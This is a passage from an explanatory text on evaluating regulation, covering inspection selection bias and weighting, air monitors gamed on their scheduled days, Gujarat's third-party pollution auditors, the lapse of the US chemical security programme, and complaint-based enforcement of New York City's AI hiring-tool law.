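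When fines are equal and their total doesn't increase, plants that are expensive to clean up have little reason to invest, so they accumulate in the high-priority group. The overall investment rate falls only slightly, from 0.54% to 0.47% of quarters, so the damage comes mainly from changes in which plants invest and when.

This explanation depends on plants having different costs. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants had the same costs, damages rose only 21%, from $1.54 million to $1.87 million. The model with different costs is probably better, because it comes closer to matching how often plants made repeated investments. But its estimate of $4.0 million has a standard error of about $1 million, so the true figure could plausibly be between $2 million and $6 million.

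The pollution figures are also indirect. The researchers had emissions data only for 2008 and 2011, which they used to calculate the average emissions of plants with each status. In the simulation, a plant that becomes a high priority violator therefore pollutes as much as the average plant with that status. If the existing high priority violators are dirty for lasting reasons, such as old equipment, the simulation overstates how much pollution would rise when other plants joined them. The model also leaves out small improvements in how plants operate, so it understates the benefit of escalating fines if they encourage those improvements too.

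The results support having some escalation more strongly than they support increasing it. In the model, doubling the fines for high priority violators would reduce damages by only about 3%. In 2014, after the period studied, the EPA narrowed the criteria for high priority status and abolished a watch list of plants that had been slow to resolve their violations.

### When inspection looks harmful

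When inspections depend on past violations, comparing violations at inspected and uninspected plants can give the wrong estimate of an inspection's effect, even if every violation is on record.

Suppose a regulator inspects 80 of 100 plants with bad records and 20 of 100 plants with good ones. Without an inspection, a plant with a bad record later commits 10 violations and a plant with a good record commits 2. An inspection halves both numbers.

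| | Bad record | Good record | Raw average | Average with record groups weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 80 plants, 5 violations each | 20 plants, 1 violation each | 4.2 | 3 |
| Not inspected | 20 plants, 10 violations each | 80 plants, 2 violations each | 3.6 | 6 |

Inspected plants average 4.2 violations and uninspected ones 3.6, so inspections seem to increase violations by about 17%. This happens because 80% of the inspected plants have bad records, compared with 20% of the uninspected ones. Giving the two record groups equal weight, since each has 100 plants, changes the averages to 3 for inspected plants and 6 for uninspected ones, which correctly shows that inspection halves violations.

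The evaluator can also get the same result by weighting each plant by the inverse of its chance of being in the group where it ended up. Plants with good records had a 20% chance of inspection, so each of the 20 inspected counts as five plants. Plants with bad records had an 80% chance, so each of the 80 inspected counts as 1.25. The inspected group then represents 100 plants of each kind, and so does the uninspected group when weighted the same way. Tax audits are weighted similarly, but here the evaluator weights both groups to compare them.

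A before-and-after comparison would not be a safe alternative, because many plants with bad records would improve anyway through regression to the mean.

### When one inspection leads to another

A second round of inspections makes things harder, because the first round has changed the records that the regulator uses to plan the second.

Suppose a regulator inspects 100 of 200 similar plants, chosen by lottery, in the first year. Many of the inspected plants repair their equipment as a result. By the end of the year, 20 of them have bad records, compared with 60 of the other 100. In the second year, the regulator inspects 80% of plants with bad records and 20% of those with good ones, whether or not it inspected them in the first year. As before, a plant not inspected that year commits 10 violations if its record is bad and 2 if it is good, and an inspection halves these numbers.

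If the regulator had inspected every plant in both years, 20% would have had bad records and committed 5 violations each, and 80% would have had good records and committed 1 each, for an average of 1.8. If it had inspected no plants in either year, 60% would have committed 10 violations each and 40% would have committed 2 each, for an average of 6.8. Two inspections therefore reduce violations by 74%.

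An evaluator who ignores the records will find a much smaller effect. The 32 plants that the regulator inspected twice (16 with bad records, 16 with good) average 3 violations, while the 44 it never inspected (12 bad, 32 good) average 4.2. The apparent reduction is only 28%, because the second inspection went mainly to plants with bad records.

Comparing only plants with the same record doesn't solve the problem. Among plants with bad records, those inspected twice commit 5 violations and those never inspected commit 10. Among plants with good records, the figures are 1 and 2. Both comparisons show a 50% reduction, which is the effect of the second inspection alone. The first inspection worked by moving plants from the bad group to the good one, and comparisons within each group leave out that benefit.

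Holding a plant's record constant can also introduce a new bias. A plant that still has a bad record after an inspection may be worse run than a plant with a bad record that has never been inspected. If poor management also leads to more violations later, the first inspection could seem to have done harm. The evaluator has to account for the record because it affects which plants get a second inspection, but can't simply hold it constant because the first inspection also affects it.

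The epidemiologist James Robins developed methods for the same problem in medicine. Doctors treating HIV, for example, used a patient's immune-cell count to decide whether to prescribe a drug, but earlier treatment had affected that count. One solution was to apply inverse probability weighting at every stage of treatment, using the patient's history up to that point.

In the example, the first-year lottery gave every plant the same chance, so only the second-year weights matter. Of the plants inspected twice, the 16 with bad records count as 20 (16/0.8) and the 16 with good records count as 80 (16/0.2). This restores the mix that the first inspection produced, and the average is 1.8. Of the plants never inspected, the 12 with bad records count as 60 and the 32 with good records count as 40, giving an average of 6.8. The weighted comparison therefore shows the full reduction of 74%:

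| Method | Inspected twice | Never inspected | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the record | 3 | 4.2 | 28% |
| Compare plants with the same record | 5 or 1 | 10 or 2 | 50% |
| Weight by the chance of inspection | 1.8 | 6.8 | 74% |

If inspection in the first year also depends on a plant's history, the chances for the two years multiply. A plant with a 20% chance of inspection in the first year and an 80% chance in the second has a 16% chance of both, so it counts as 1/0.16, or 6.25, plants.

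An inspection can also make a record worse by uncovering a violation, which creates a feedback loop like the one in tax audits. Weighting can correct for this too if the evaluator has the full sequence of records and inspections.

### Where weighting fails

Inverse probability weighting requires that, among plants with each kind of history, some are inspected and some are not, just as weighting tax audits requires every kind of return to have some chance of an audit. The estimate is also unreliable when nearly all plants with the same history are inspected, or nearly none are. If the regulator inspected 99 of the 100 plants with bad records, the remaining plant would represent all 100 in the estimate of outcomes without inspection, and an accident there could change the result completely.

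Long histories make such gaps more likely. About 40% of high priority violators had an inspection in a given quarter. If inspections were independent from one quarter to the next, a plant that kept this status would have a 13% chance of going a year without one and less than a 2% chance of going two years. An evaluator could therefore estimate the effect of one quarter's inspection fairly easily, but would have few plants for estimating the effect of two years without inspections.

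As with tax audits, the method also gives wrong results if officials choose cases for reasons that don't appear in the data. A regulator can help by using a fixed rule and keeping the scores it produces. Texas does this for its water-pollution and hazardous-waste rules (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026, *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*). Each plant has one score for its own history and another for the history of all its owner's plants.

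But under the Texan system, a violation at one plant can bring inspectors to other plants with the same owner, so those owners have a reason to improve plants that nobody has inspected. If inspecting one plant improves the others, then comparing it with them understates what the inspection achieved. Leisten and Vreugdenhil conclude that most of the benefit of using owners' scores comes from this incentive. When they simulated an increase in inspections for firms with several plants, choosing plants by their own scores led to pollution costs 55% lower than choosing without regard to scores, and choosing by owners' scores made them 76% lower. These costs reflect how the regulator seems to value different kinds of pollution, though the results were similar with more direct measures.

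Like the OSHA lottery, weighting misses deterrence that affects every plant. So to estimate what would happen without larger fines for repeated violations, Blundell and colleagues needed a model of how plants respond to expected penalties.

Neither weighting nor a lottery can correct false or missing records. The examples assume that the evaluator knows how many violations happen at uninspected plants, but in practice many of those would go unrecorded. If the records in the first example included every violation at inspected plants but only 30% of those at uninspected plants, the weighted averages would be 3 for inspected plants and 1.8 for uninspected plants, and inspection would look harmful again. The evaluator still needs an independent outcome measure.

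### Cleaner air on monitored days

Satellites provide such a measure for particulate matter, the fine particles and droplets that make air hazy and damage health. The EPA sets particulate limits for counties and uses ground monitors to check whether counties meet them. If a county exceeds a limit, its factories face stricter rules and the federal government can withhold money for roads, so local officials have reason to want low readings.

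Many monitors draw air through a filter that someone has to collect and take to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets some of them operate only every sixth day, on dates it publishes a year in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to see how polluted the air was on the other five days.

Near 1,193 sites that monitor pollution every sixth day, the satellite detected 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The difference is about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly level across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, the monitored day.

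Zou tested several innocent explanations. Weekly traffic patterns can't easily explain a six-day cycle, because the monitored day moves through the week. Controlling for the weather, season and day of the week made almost no difference. If the monitored dates had happened to have cleaner air, the same pattern should have appeared around monitors that ran every day, but it did not. It was also absent around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured hazardous pollutants with no legal limit.

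Zou also looked at 490 places where a six-day monitor closed. Before it closed, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days averaged about 2.1%. Afterwards, Zou used the calendar to identify the days that would have been monitored and found that the gap had disappeared. Pollution had risen on those days and changed little on the others, so people had probably been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to unmonitored ones.

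The satellite is an imperfect substitute for a ground monitor because it passes over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures particles in the whole column of air above an area ten kilometres square. A 1.6% difference in that column need not mean a 1.6% difference in the air people breathe. But satellite errors alone could produce the gap only if they followed the EPA's monitoring schedule, and did so only in places where a regulated six-day monitor was operating, which seems very unlikely.

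If the average gap of 1.6% also applied at ground level, a site's recorded yearly average would be about 1.3% too low, which would have little effect on most counties' results. But the gap was largest where an error is most likely to change the regulator's decision. It was more than 7% when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and close to zero when pollution was far below it. If a gap of 7% lasted all year, a county with a recorded average of 14.5 would have a true average of about 15.3, which is above the limit.

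The monitors accurately measured air that was unusually clean because people knew the monitors were running. An evaluator who used those readings to judge whether the legal limits had worked would count temporary reductions in pollution as if they had lasted all week.

Factories may not have acted alone, since they don't usually see the previous month's readings quickly enough to respond to them. Local governments do, and Zou found evidence of their involvement by examining 6,232 public air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. Officials were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. The evidence that officials also coordinated with factories is weaker. Large gaps were more common in counties with many jobs in wood products, an industry with spare capacity that can shift production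 between days fairly easily, but this correlation doesn't show that anyone asked the plants to do so.

A random schedule would be an obvious remedy, but it couldn't be kept secret from the local agencies, which run the monitors and would have to know when to collect the filters. Another remedy is to monitor more often. Around monitors that operated every third day, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou still found a gap around the every-third-day monitors that were far from any daily monitor. EPA figures from 1993 put the yearly cost of a site at about $21,000 on a six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily monitoring.

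More frequent monitoring won't help if someone switches the monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether local governments skipped readings when they expected bad air, by checking whether monitors stopped working during those governments' pollution alerts. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found groups that showed this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Filling such gaps with a monitor's average reading would make the air look cleaner than it was, because the missing days would be dirtier than the rest.

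### Changing who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the regulator relied on readings from private auditors whom the polluting plants chose and paid. An auditor who reports high pollution may lose the client. Companies commonly choose and pay their financial auditors too, and a similar question arises over who pays evaluators of AI models.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit an annual audit based on three visits. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who submitted false reports. But the plants in the study that reported what they paid for an audit had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. This was generally less than it cost to take and analyse the readings properly, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never made.

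Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. In each of two industrial regions, they chose half of the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that was high enough to cover the work.
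- Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the rechecks showed them to be.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the independent agency recheck a random sample of these plants to measure false reporting under the old system.

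Under that system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they would look plausible. The new system reduced the share of false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from changed incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors.

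About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers independently measured pollution at all the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the way the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. More accurate records apparently made those penalties a more serious threat.

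An official who saw only the audit reports might have concluded that the reform had achieved nothing. Under the old system, the reports understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The new system reduced that understatement by 0.15 to 0.21, while true pollution fell by 0.21. If pollution had already fallen when the auditors took their readings, and the units are comparable, the two changes would have roughly cancelled out, leaving the average reported reading about the same under both systems.

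The researchers could tell the difference because they had assigned the new system at random and measured pollution themselves. Every plant under the new system received all four parts, so they could not determine how much each part contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but the experiment did not test this separately. A regulator that adopted only the cheapest part, such as assigning auditors at random without rechecking their work, might not get the same results. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the researchers took the findings to Indian government agencies and to the EPA.

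## Chemical plant security: the case for renewing a programme

Researchers in Gujarat could measure a factory's pollution directly, but evaluators of a programme that guards against terrorism have very little to measure, because a decade may well pass without an attack on a chemical plant whether or not the government tries to prevent one. The United States ran such a programme from 2007 until July 2023, when Congress let it lapse without knowing whether it had worked.

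### What plants had to do

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to write security rules for high-risk chemical plants, and the department introduced the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards the following year. GAO (2018) describes the procedure. A plant with more than a set amount of any of 322 chemicals had to report it in an online survey. The department then estimated the risk that terrorists would release, steal or sabotage the chemicals, and sorted the most dangerous plants into four tiers. These plants had to assess their own vulnerabilities and write a security plan that met 18 standards for such things as fences, access and cybersecurity. Inspectors visited before the department approved the plan, and returned regularly to check that the plant was following it.

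More than 40,000 plants went through this screening, and about 3,200 were on the high-risk list in 2023. Listed plants also had to check whether staff and unescorted visitors had terrorist ties. Companies can't see the government's terrorist watchlist, so the department offered to check names against it, starting in December 2015 for the riskiest plants and in July 2019 for all listed plants.

Congress never made the programme permanent, but extended its legal authority four times, once for only 15 months. According to HS Today's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire*, President Trump signed the last extension a day before the programme was due to expire.

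In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend the programme for two more years. The Senate was about to leave for its summer recess, so Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired its homeland security committee, asked for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He offered to let the extension through if the Senate also passed his bill to check every new proposal for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused, and the programme expired the next day. The Senate debate is in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

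The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that ran the programme, told plants in a notice, *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, that they no longer had to report chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. Three years later the programme still had no legal authority. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) reports that CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to have staff checked voluntarily, but the department declined, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

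### For and against renewal

The best argument for the programme is the size of the harm it was meant to prevent. More than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a plant that uses high-risk chemicals. In April 2013 about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded during a fire at a storage site in West, Texas, killing 15 people and injuring more than 260. The programme was already in force, so the disaster is not evidence that it worked, but it shows how much harm such chemicals can do. It also suggests why a company might spend too little on security if left alone, since the owner risks losing the plant but the neighbours could lose far more than the owner would ever pay for.

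Kelly Murray, writing as head of chemical security at CISA in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (2023), reported that the agency had been making about 160 inspections a month and that more than a third found security gaps. The gaps included unmonitored intrusion alarms and missing background checks on staff.

Supporters mainly stress the loss of vetting, which companies can't replace on their own. The department says it vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the watchlist. Murray estimated that in the first four months of the lapse, plants had to decide on access for about 36,000 people without this check, and that CISA would probably have found a match among them. Her claim is only just plausible. At the department's rate of one match per 38,000 or so people, vetting 36,000 would produce 0.94 matches on average, with a 60% chance of at least one. If plants kept hiring at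 the same rate, they would have missed about nine matches by October 2026. But a match doesn't mean the person was planning an attack, and the number of matches doesn't show how many attacks vetting prevented.

Paul opposed renewal, arguing that companies already have good reasons to protect dangerous chemicals and that insurers had required fences long before the programme existed. He thought regulation burdened firms, kept new competitors out and duplicated other programmes. Dow, BASF and several industry associations wanted the programme renewed, which Peters presented as a point in its favour. But if Paul were right, big companies would also support it, since they can afford the paperwork more easily than a new rival can. Their support is therefore weak evidence for either side, although Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* notes that some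 of the associations represent small companies too.

The evidence that the programme was costly and duplicated others is weaker than Paul suggested. In the Federal Register (2020), CISA estimated that the programme had cost 83% less than the government predicted in 2007, though CISA was assessing its own programme. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021), which Paul cited, found eight other federal programmes with requirements or guidance that generally matched at least half of the 18 standards. But GAO identified only about 550 of the 3,300 regulated plants, or 16%, as also being subject to other programmes. This overlap is a reason to coordinate the programmes. GAO made seven recommendations, and the department had carried out five of them by the time of the Senate debate, according to ICIS's *Senator’s opposition ends US chem plant security programme* (2023).

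Paul had a stronger argument when he complained that his committee had held no hearing since the previous extension on whether the programme worked. Nobody had shown that the programme reduced attacks, and the department's performance measures could not have shown this.

### What the department measured

In 2015 GAO concluded that the department did not effectively measure the programme's results. The department's main measure was supposed to reflect the security improvements that plants had made, but it included some that nobody had verified. The department agreed to count an improvement only after an inspector or someone else had confirmed it.

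In 2016 the department began to develop a new score. It gave points for what a plant's security plan said about detecting intruders, delaying them, responding to an attack, cybersecurity and management. A metal fence might earn more points than a vinyl one, for instance. The department would score a plant's first submitted plan and its final approved plan, and treat the difference as the improvement due to the programme.

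Officials told GAO that the score was not meant to measure risk. GAO replied that reducing risk was the purpose of the programme, and recommended using the first plan to estimate how vulnerable each plant had been at the start. The department objected that this was hard to do accurately. GAO agreed that it was hard but thought an imperfect baseline would be better than none.

Williams Mullen's *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that plants improve their security by nearly 60% to comply. Even if that is right, a 60% better score doesn't mean a 60% lower chance of a successful attack. An attacker needs only one way in, so a plant could double its points for fences and remain just as easy to rob through an unlocked delivery gate. GAO's baseline would bring the score closer to a plant's actual vulnerability, but it would not show what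 would have happened without the programme.

Inspection results are also hard to interpret. Between fiscal year 2014 and May 2018, the department inspected plants 3,553 times to check that they were following their approved plans, and it issued only two orders for corrective action. One went to a plant where inspectors found neither the chain-link fence nor the alarmed gate that its plan described around its chemicals. Judging by the two orders alone, nearly every plant would seem secure, but Murray's figure of more than a third suggests widespread problems.

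Both figures may be accurate, since most gaps never led to an order. Officials said they preferred to help plants comply, and they telephoned before inspections so plants could prepare. Because of this advance notice, inspectors may find a plant in better condition than usual, as may also happen with the air monitors that ran on published dates. Murray's figure may also include first visits to new plants, where gaps are more likely. A better measure would track the same plants over several visits, because the share with gaps should fall if inspections produce lasting improvements.

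Even the number of high-risk plants depended on how the department calculated risk. In 2015 GAO estimated that more than 2,700 plants had misreported how far a toxic cloud could spread from their site. The department then took over that calculation and revised the rest of its method. By February 2018, it had moved 889 lower-risk plants onto the high-risk list and taken 430 others off. Of the plants that stayed on the list, 57% had changed tier. Some plants had changed what they stored, but much of the change came from the new method.

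### Do quiet years prove success?

Officials had no good measure of risk, so they pointed to the absence of attacks. In *Homeland security official* (The Advocate, 2019), Brian Harrell, a senior CISA official, wrote that the country had not suffered attacks like those in Europe and the Middle East because of its success in chemical security. His argument resembles the claim that OSHA must have caused the fall in workplace deaths since 1970, but it is even harder to test because there were so few attacks to begin with.

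Supporters of a programme can argue that few attacks show it is working and that many attacks show the country needs it more than ever. Someone who reasons like this will favour renewal however many attacks there are, so the number of attacks isn't evidence for renewal.

Evidence supports the claim that a programme works only if that evidence is more likely when the programme works than when it doesn't. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio:

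likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the programme works) / P(evidence if it does not)

To find the odds they should now give the claim, a person multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. Suppose the chance of ten years without an attack is 0.99 with a working programme and 0.95 with a useless one. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Someone who began with even odds (50%) that the programme worked should be only 51% confident after ten years without an attack. At this rate, it would take more than 500 such years to reach 90%.

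These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on them. If a useless programme had only a 40% chance of ten quiet years and a working one had 90%, the ratio would be 2.25 and belief that the programme works would rise from 50% to 69%. Quiet years are therefore good evidence only where attacks would otherwise be common. Harrell tried to show that they would be by comparing the United States with Europe and the Middle East, but those regions differ from the United States in many ways besides their rules for chemical plants.

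An attack would be much stronger evidence than a quiet decade, and it would count against the programme. With the first pair of probabilities, the chance of at least one attack in ten years is 0.01 if the programme works and 0.05 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.2, so an attack would reduce a 50% belief that the programme works to 17%.

Opponents can make the opposite mistake by taking quiet years as proof that there was never any danger. People call this the preparedness paradox: when precautions succeed, nothing happens, so the precautions look unnecessary. Suppose someone thinks there are three equally likely possibilities:

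| | Chance of ten quiet years | Belief after ten quiet years | Belief after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is little danger anyway | 99% | 33.8% | 14.3% |
| The danger is real and the programme works | 99% | 33.8% | 14.3% |
| The danger is real and the programme is useless | 95% | 32.4% | 71.4% |

Quiet years are equally likely under the first possibility and the second, so to choose between them a legislator would need other evidence, such as intelligence about plots or the number of suspicious attempts to buy chemicals.

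The claim that attacks prove need is partly right. As the last column shows, an attack raises the probability that the danger is real from 67% to 86%, which strengthens the case for doing something. But it also makes it less likely that the existing programme works, which is a reason to change the programme before renewing it.

### Keeping a programme that nobody has proved

A legislator who doubts that the programme works can still reasonably vote to renew it if an attack would be bad enough and the programme is cheap enough.

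Suppose the programme costs the government and industry $1 billion over ten years, and there is a 50% chance that it cuts the risk of an attack in that time from 5% to 1%. On average it reduces the risk by two percentage points, so it is worth the money if an attack would do more than $50 billion of harm. If the chance that it works is only 10%, an attack would have to do more than $250 billion of harm. The department says the worst case could have an impact equivalent to a nuclear explosion, so even $250 billion of harm may be possible.

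This reasoning can justify almost any precaution against a large enough disaster, so it is more useful for comparing ways to spend the same money. Andrew Garbarino, a Republican congressman, proposed setting aside $70 million in a spending bill to administer the programme. Vetting alone cost CISA about $500,000 a year, or $5 million over ten years. If an attack would do $50 billion of harm, vetting would pay for itself by reducing the ten-year risk by 0.01 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the cost to companies and the harm to anyone wrongly matched to the watchlist, but it suggests that a legislator who doubts the value of inspections could still want to restore vetting.

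High stakes also make it more valuable to know whether a programme works, since a useless one may lead people to neglect better protection. They are a good reason to renew a programme for a few years while testing whether it works, but not to keep renewing it without ever trying to test it.

### What the lapse could have taught

Congress created a natural experiment by ending the programme, a change that researchers did not plan but might learn from as if they had. Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House homeland security committee, had already asked GAO to study what would happen without the programme. "I guess we'll find out this way," he told Bloomberg Government. Paul predicted that nobody would notice, because companies would not tear down their fences.

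More than three years later, neither prediction has been properly tested. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed the effects of the lapse. Its officials believed that security had suffered, but the inspections that might have shown this ended the day the programme lapsed. CISA had been finding gaps on more than 50 visits a month, and that number fell to zero because the share of gaps being recorded fell to zero.

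The lapse also left GAO without data on past inspections and violations that it considered reliable enough to analyse, because CISA was no longer ensuring the data's quality. GAO relied instead on interviews with officials, an industry council, three trade associations and six companies. Nearly all said losing the vetting was the biggest problem. They know the plants well, but the officials had run the programme and the companies had already paid to comply with it. GAO also says the interviews don't represent the whole industry.

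The absence of attacks since 2023 can't settle the matter either. If the risk of an attack over ten years is 5% without the programme and 1% with it, the chance of three years without an attack after the programme ends is 98.5%. If the programme made no difference and the risk was always 1%, the chance is 99.7%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Paul was right would therefore raise that estimate to only 50.3% after three years without an attack.

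Researchers could still learn something by inspecting security directly. Plants that other federal programmes also covered kept some of their obligations after July 2023, while the rest lost most of theirs. If researchers visited a random sample from both groups and compared each plant with its last approved plan, a larger decline in the second group would suggest that the rules had mattered. The two groups may differ in other ways, and old plans describe what a plant promised as well as what it did. But broken alarms are much more common than attacks, so a few hundred visits might be enough to detect a difference.

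Such a study should pay special attention to new plants. Paul was probably right that existing plants would keep their fences, and some may have maintained other measures because they expected Congress to revive the programme. Plants that first acquired dangerous chemicals after the lapse never had to meet the standards. Murray estimated that there were at least 200 such plants within four months. If the programme mattered, the effects of its lapse should appear first at these plants, and a study of only older plants would underestimate the long-term effect.

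Plants choose whether to take part in ChemLock, CISA's voluntary scheme, so its participants are a poor substitute for a random sample. With the staff cuts of 2025, CISA ended most of its on-site assessments, so a later decline in security could be due to the loss of free advice rather than the loss of regulation. Visits soon after July 2023, when about 100 inspectors were still in their jobs with no inspections to do, would have distinguished between these causes.

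### Expiry dates and evaluation plans

A sunset clause, which gives a law a fixed expiry date, forces legislators to decide whether a programme should continue, but it doesn't make anyone collect the evidence they need. Congress faced this decision five times for the chemical programme, and by the fifth the department still had no measure of whether the programme reduced risk. The House had just voted to keep the programme, with 409 members in favour, but the deadline gave one senator the power to end it. HS Today's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reports that Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House committee, blamed Republicans for waiting until the last minute.

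Some American states combine the expiry date with a formal review. In Texas, a commission of mostly legislators examines most state agencies about every 12 years, and an agency closes if the legislature doesn't renew it. This answers Paul's complaint that Congress renews programmes without examining them. But a review at the end can use only the evidence that exists by then. Reviewers will have no baseline if the agency never measured the harm, and no comparison group if it regulated every eligible firm from the first day.

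A law can prevent this by requiring an evaluation plan at the outset. The plan would name the outcome to measure, who will measure it and what they will compare it with. For chemical plants, the outcome might be how often testers could get past the fence or order a dangerous chemical under a false name. The testers should arrive or place orders unannounced, at randomly chosen plants, and the inspectors whose programme is being evaluated should not run the tests.

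The programme's delays could have provided the comparison. In 2013 GAO calculated that the department might need seven to nine years to review about 3,120 security plans, so some plants were going to wait for years in any case. If the department had reviewed the riskiest tiers first and drawn lots within each tier, it could have used the plants still waiting to see what happened without an approved plan and regular inspections. By 2015 it had cut the remaining time to between nine and 12 months, which was good for security but ended the opportunity. The two-stage introduction of vetting offered another chance, but only to measure effects on events more common than attacks.

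An evaluation plan has drawbacks too. Testing takes money from inspections, and an agency that writes its own plan may design an easy test. The plan also does not settle what should happen if the evaluation is late. A sunset clause can end a useful programme by accident, but a useless one can continue for decades if it is reviewed without an expiry date. If closing a programme by mistake could be disastrous, it seems better to let it continue for a short, fixed period until the evaluation is finished. The law should also require the agency to preserve its data if the programme ends, so that an auditor can still use it three years later.

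## AI hiring tools in New York City: enforcement that waits for complaints

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce a law on AI hiring tools, whereas CISA inspected chemical plants whether or not anyone had complained. The department has received very few complaints. That may be because employers are obeying the law, or because the people it protects can't tell when an employer breaks it.

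### What Local Law 144 requires

The city enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and the department began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking or recommendation, if that output substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. It doesn't apply to decisions about pay or dismissal, or to tools that search for people who haven't yet applied for a job, as Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains.

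Under the department's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law might therefore apply to only one of two employers that use the same software to rank applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

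An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with it while using a badly biased tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Even a complete count of violations would measure only compliance with the audit and notice rules, so it couldn't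 show how much the tools discriminate.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

### Why few applicants complain

To make a complaint, an applicant has to know that the employer used a tool, know that the law exists and know where to complain. Suppose 5% of applicants realise that a tool assessed them, 5% of those know about the law, and 20% of those find the right office and complain. The chance that any one applicant complains is then:

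0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005

If one applicant in 2,000 complained, and 100 employers broke the law with 100 applicants each, the department would receive about five complaints and miss about 95 of the employers. These figures are invented, but they show how three obstacles can combine to leave most violations unreported.

Complaints would come mostly from applicants to large employers. An employer with 10,000 applicants would attract five complaints on average, while one with 100 applicants would probably attract none, even if both had broken the law in the same way.

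An employer that fails to notify applicants also makes them less likely to complain, because they may never learn that it used a tool, and rejections rarely mention it. If a publicity campaign by the department doubled the share of applicants who knew about the law, complaints would double even if employers changed nothing.

In September 2024 a department spokesperson said that the city had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The following June, the department's commissioner told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), counts two complaints in the law's first two years. Two complaints are too few to show a trend. If complaints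 arrived at random but at a steady rate, a total of two could come from a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 every two years.

### What a missing audit means

Employers have to publish their audits, so researchers can look for violations without waiting for complaints. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job-seeker might, in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and did not submit applications. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 with jobs open in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

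The missing audits don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might use one in a way that the law doesn't cover. It might have put its audit somewhere hard to find, and a missing notice could have gone to applicants by email or post. But an employer might also have broken the law by using a covered tool without posting an audit, because it had never heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, or had decided not to publish a poor result. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether an employer that has posted nothing is breaking the law.

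It is unknown how many of the 267 employers with New York jobs used covered tools. The 14 that posted audits would be 70% of those users if there were only 20, but 7% if there were 200. Of the 26 employers that replied to a survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and nobody could check whether they were right.

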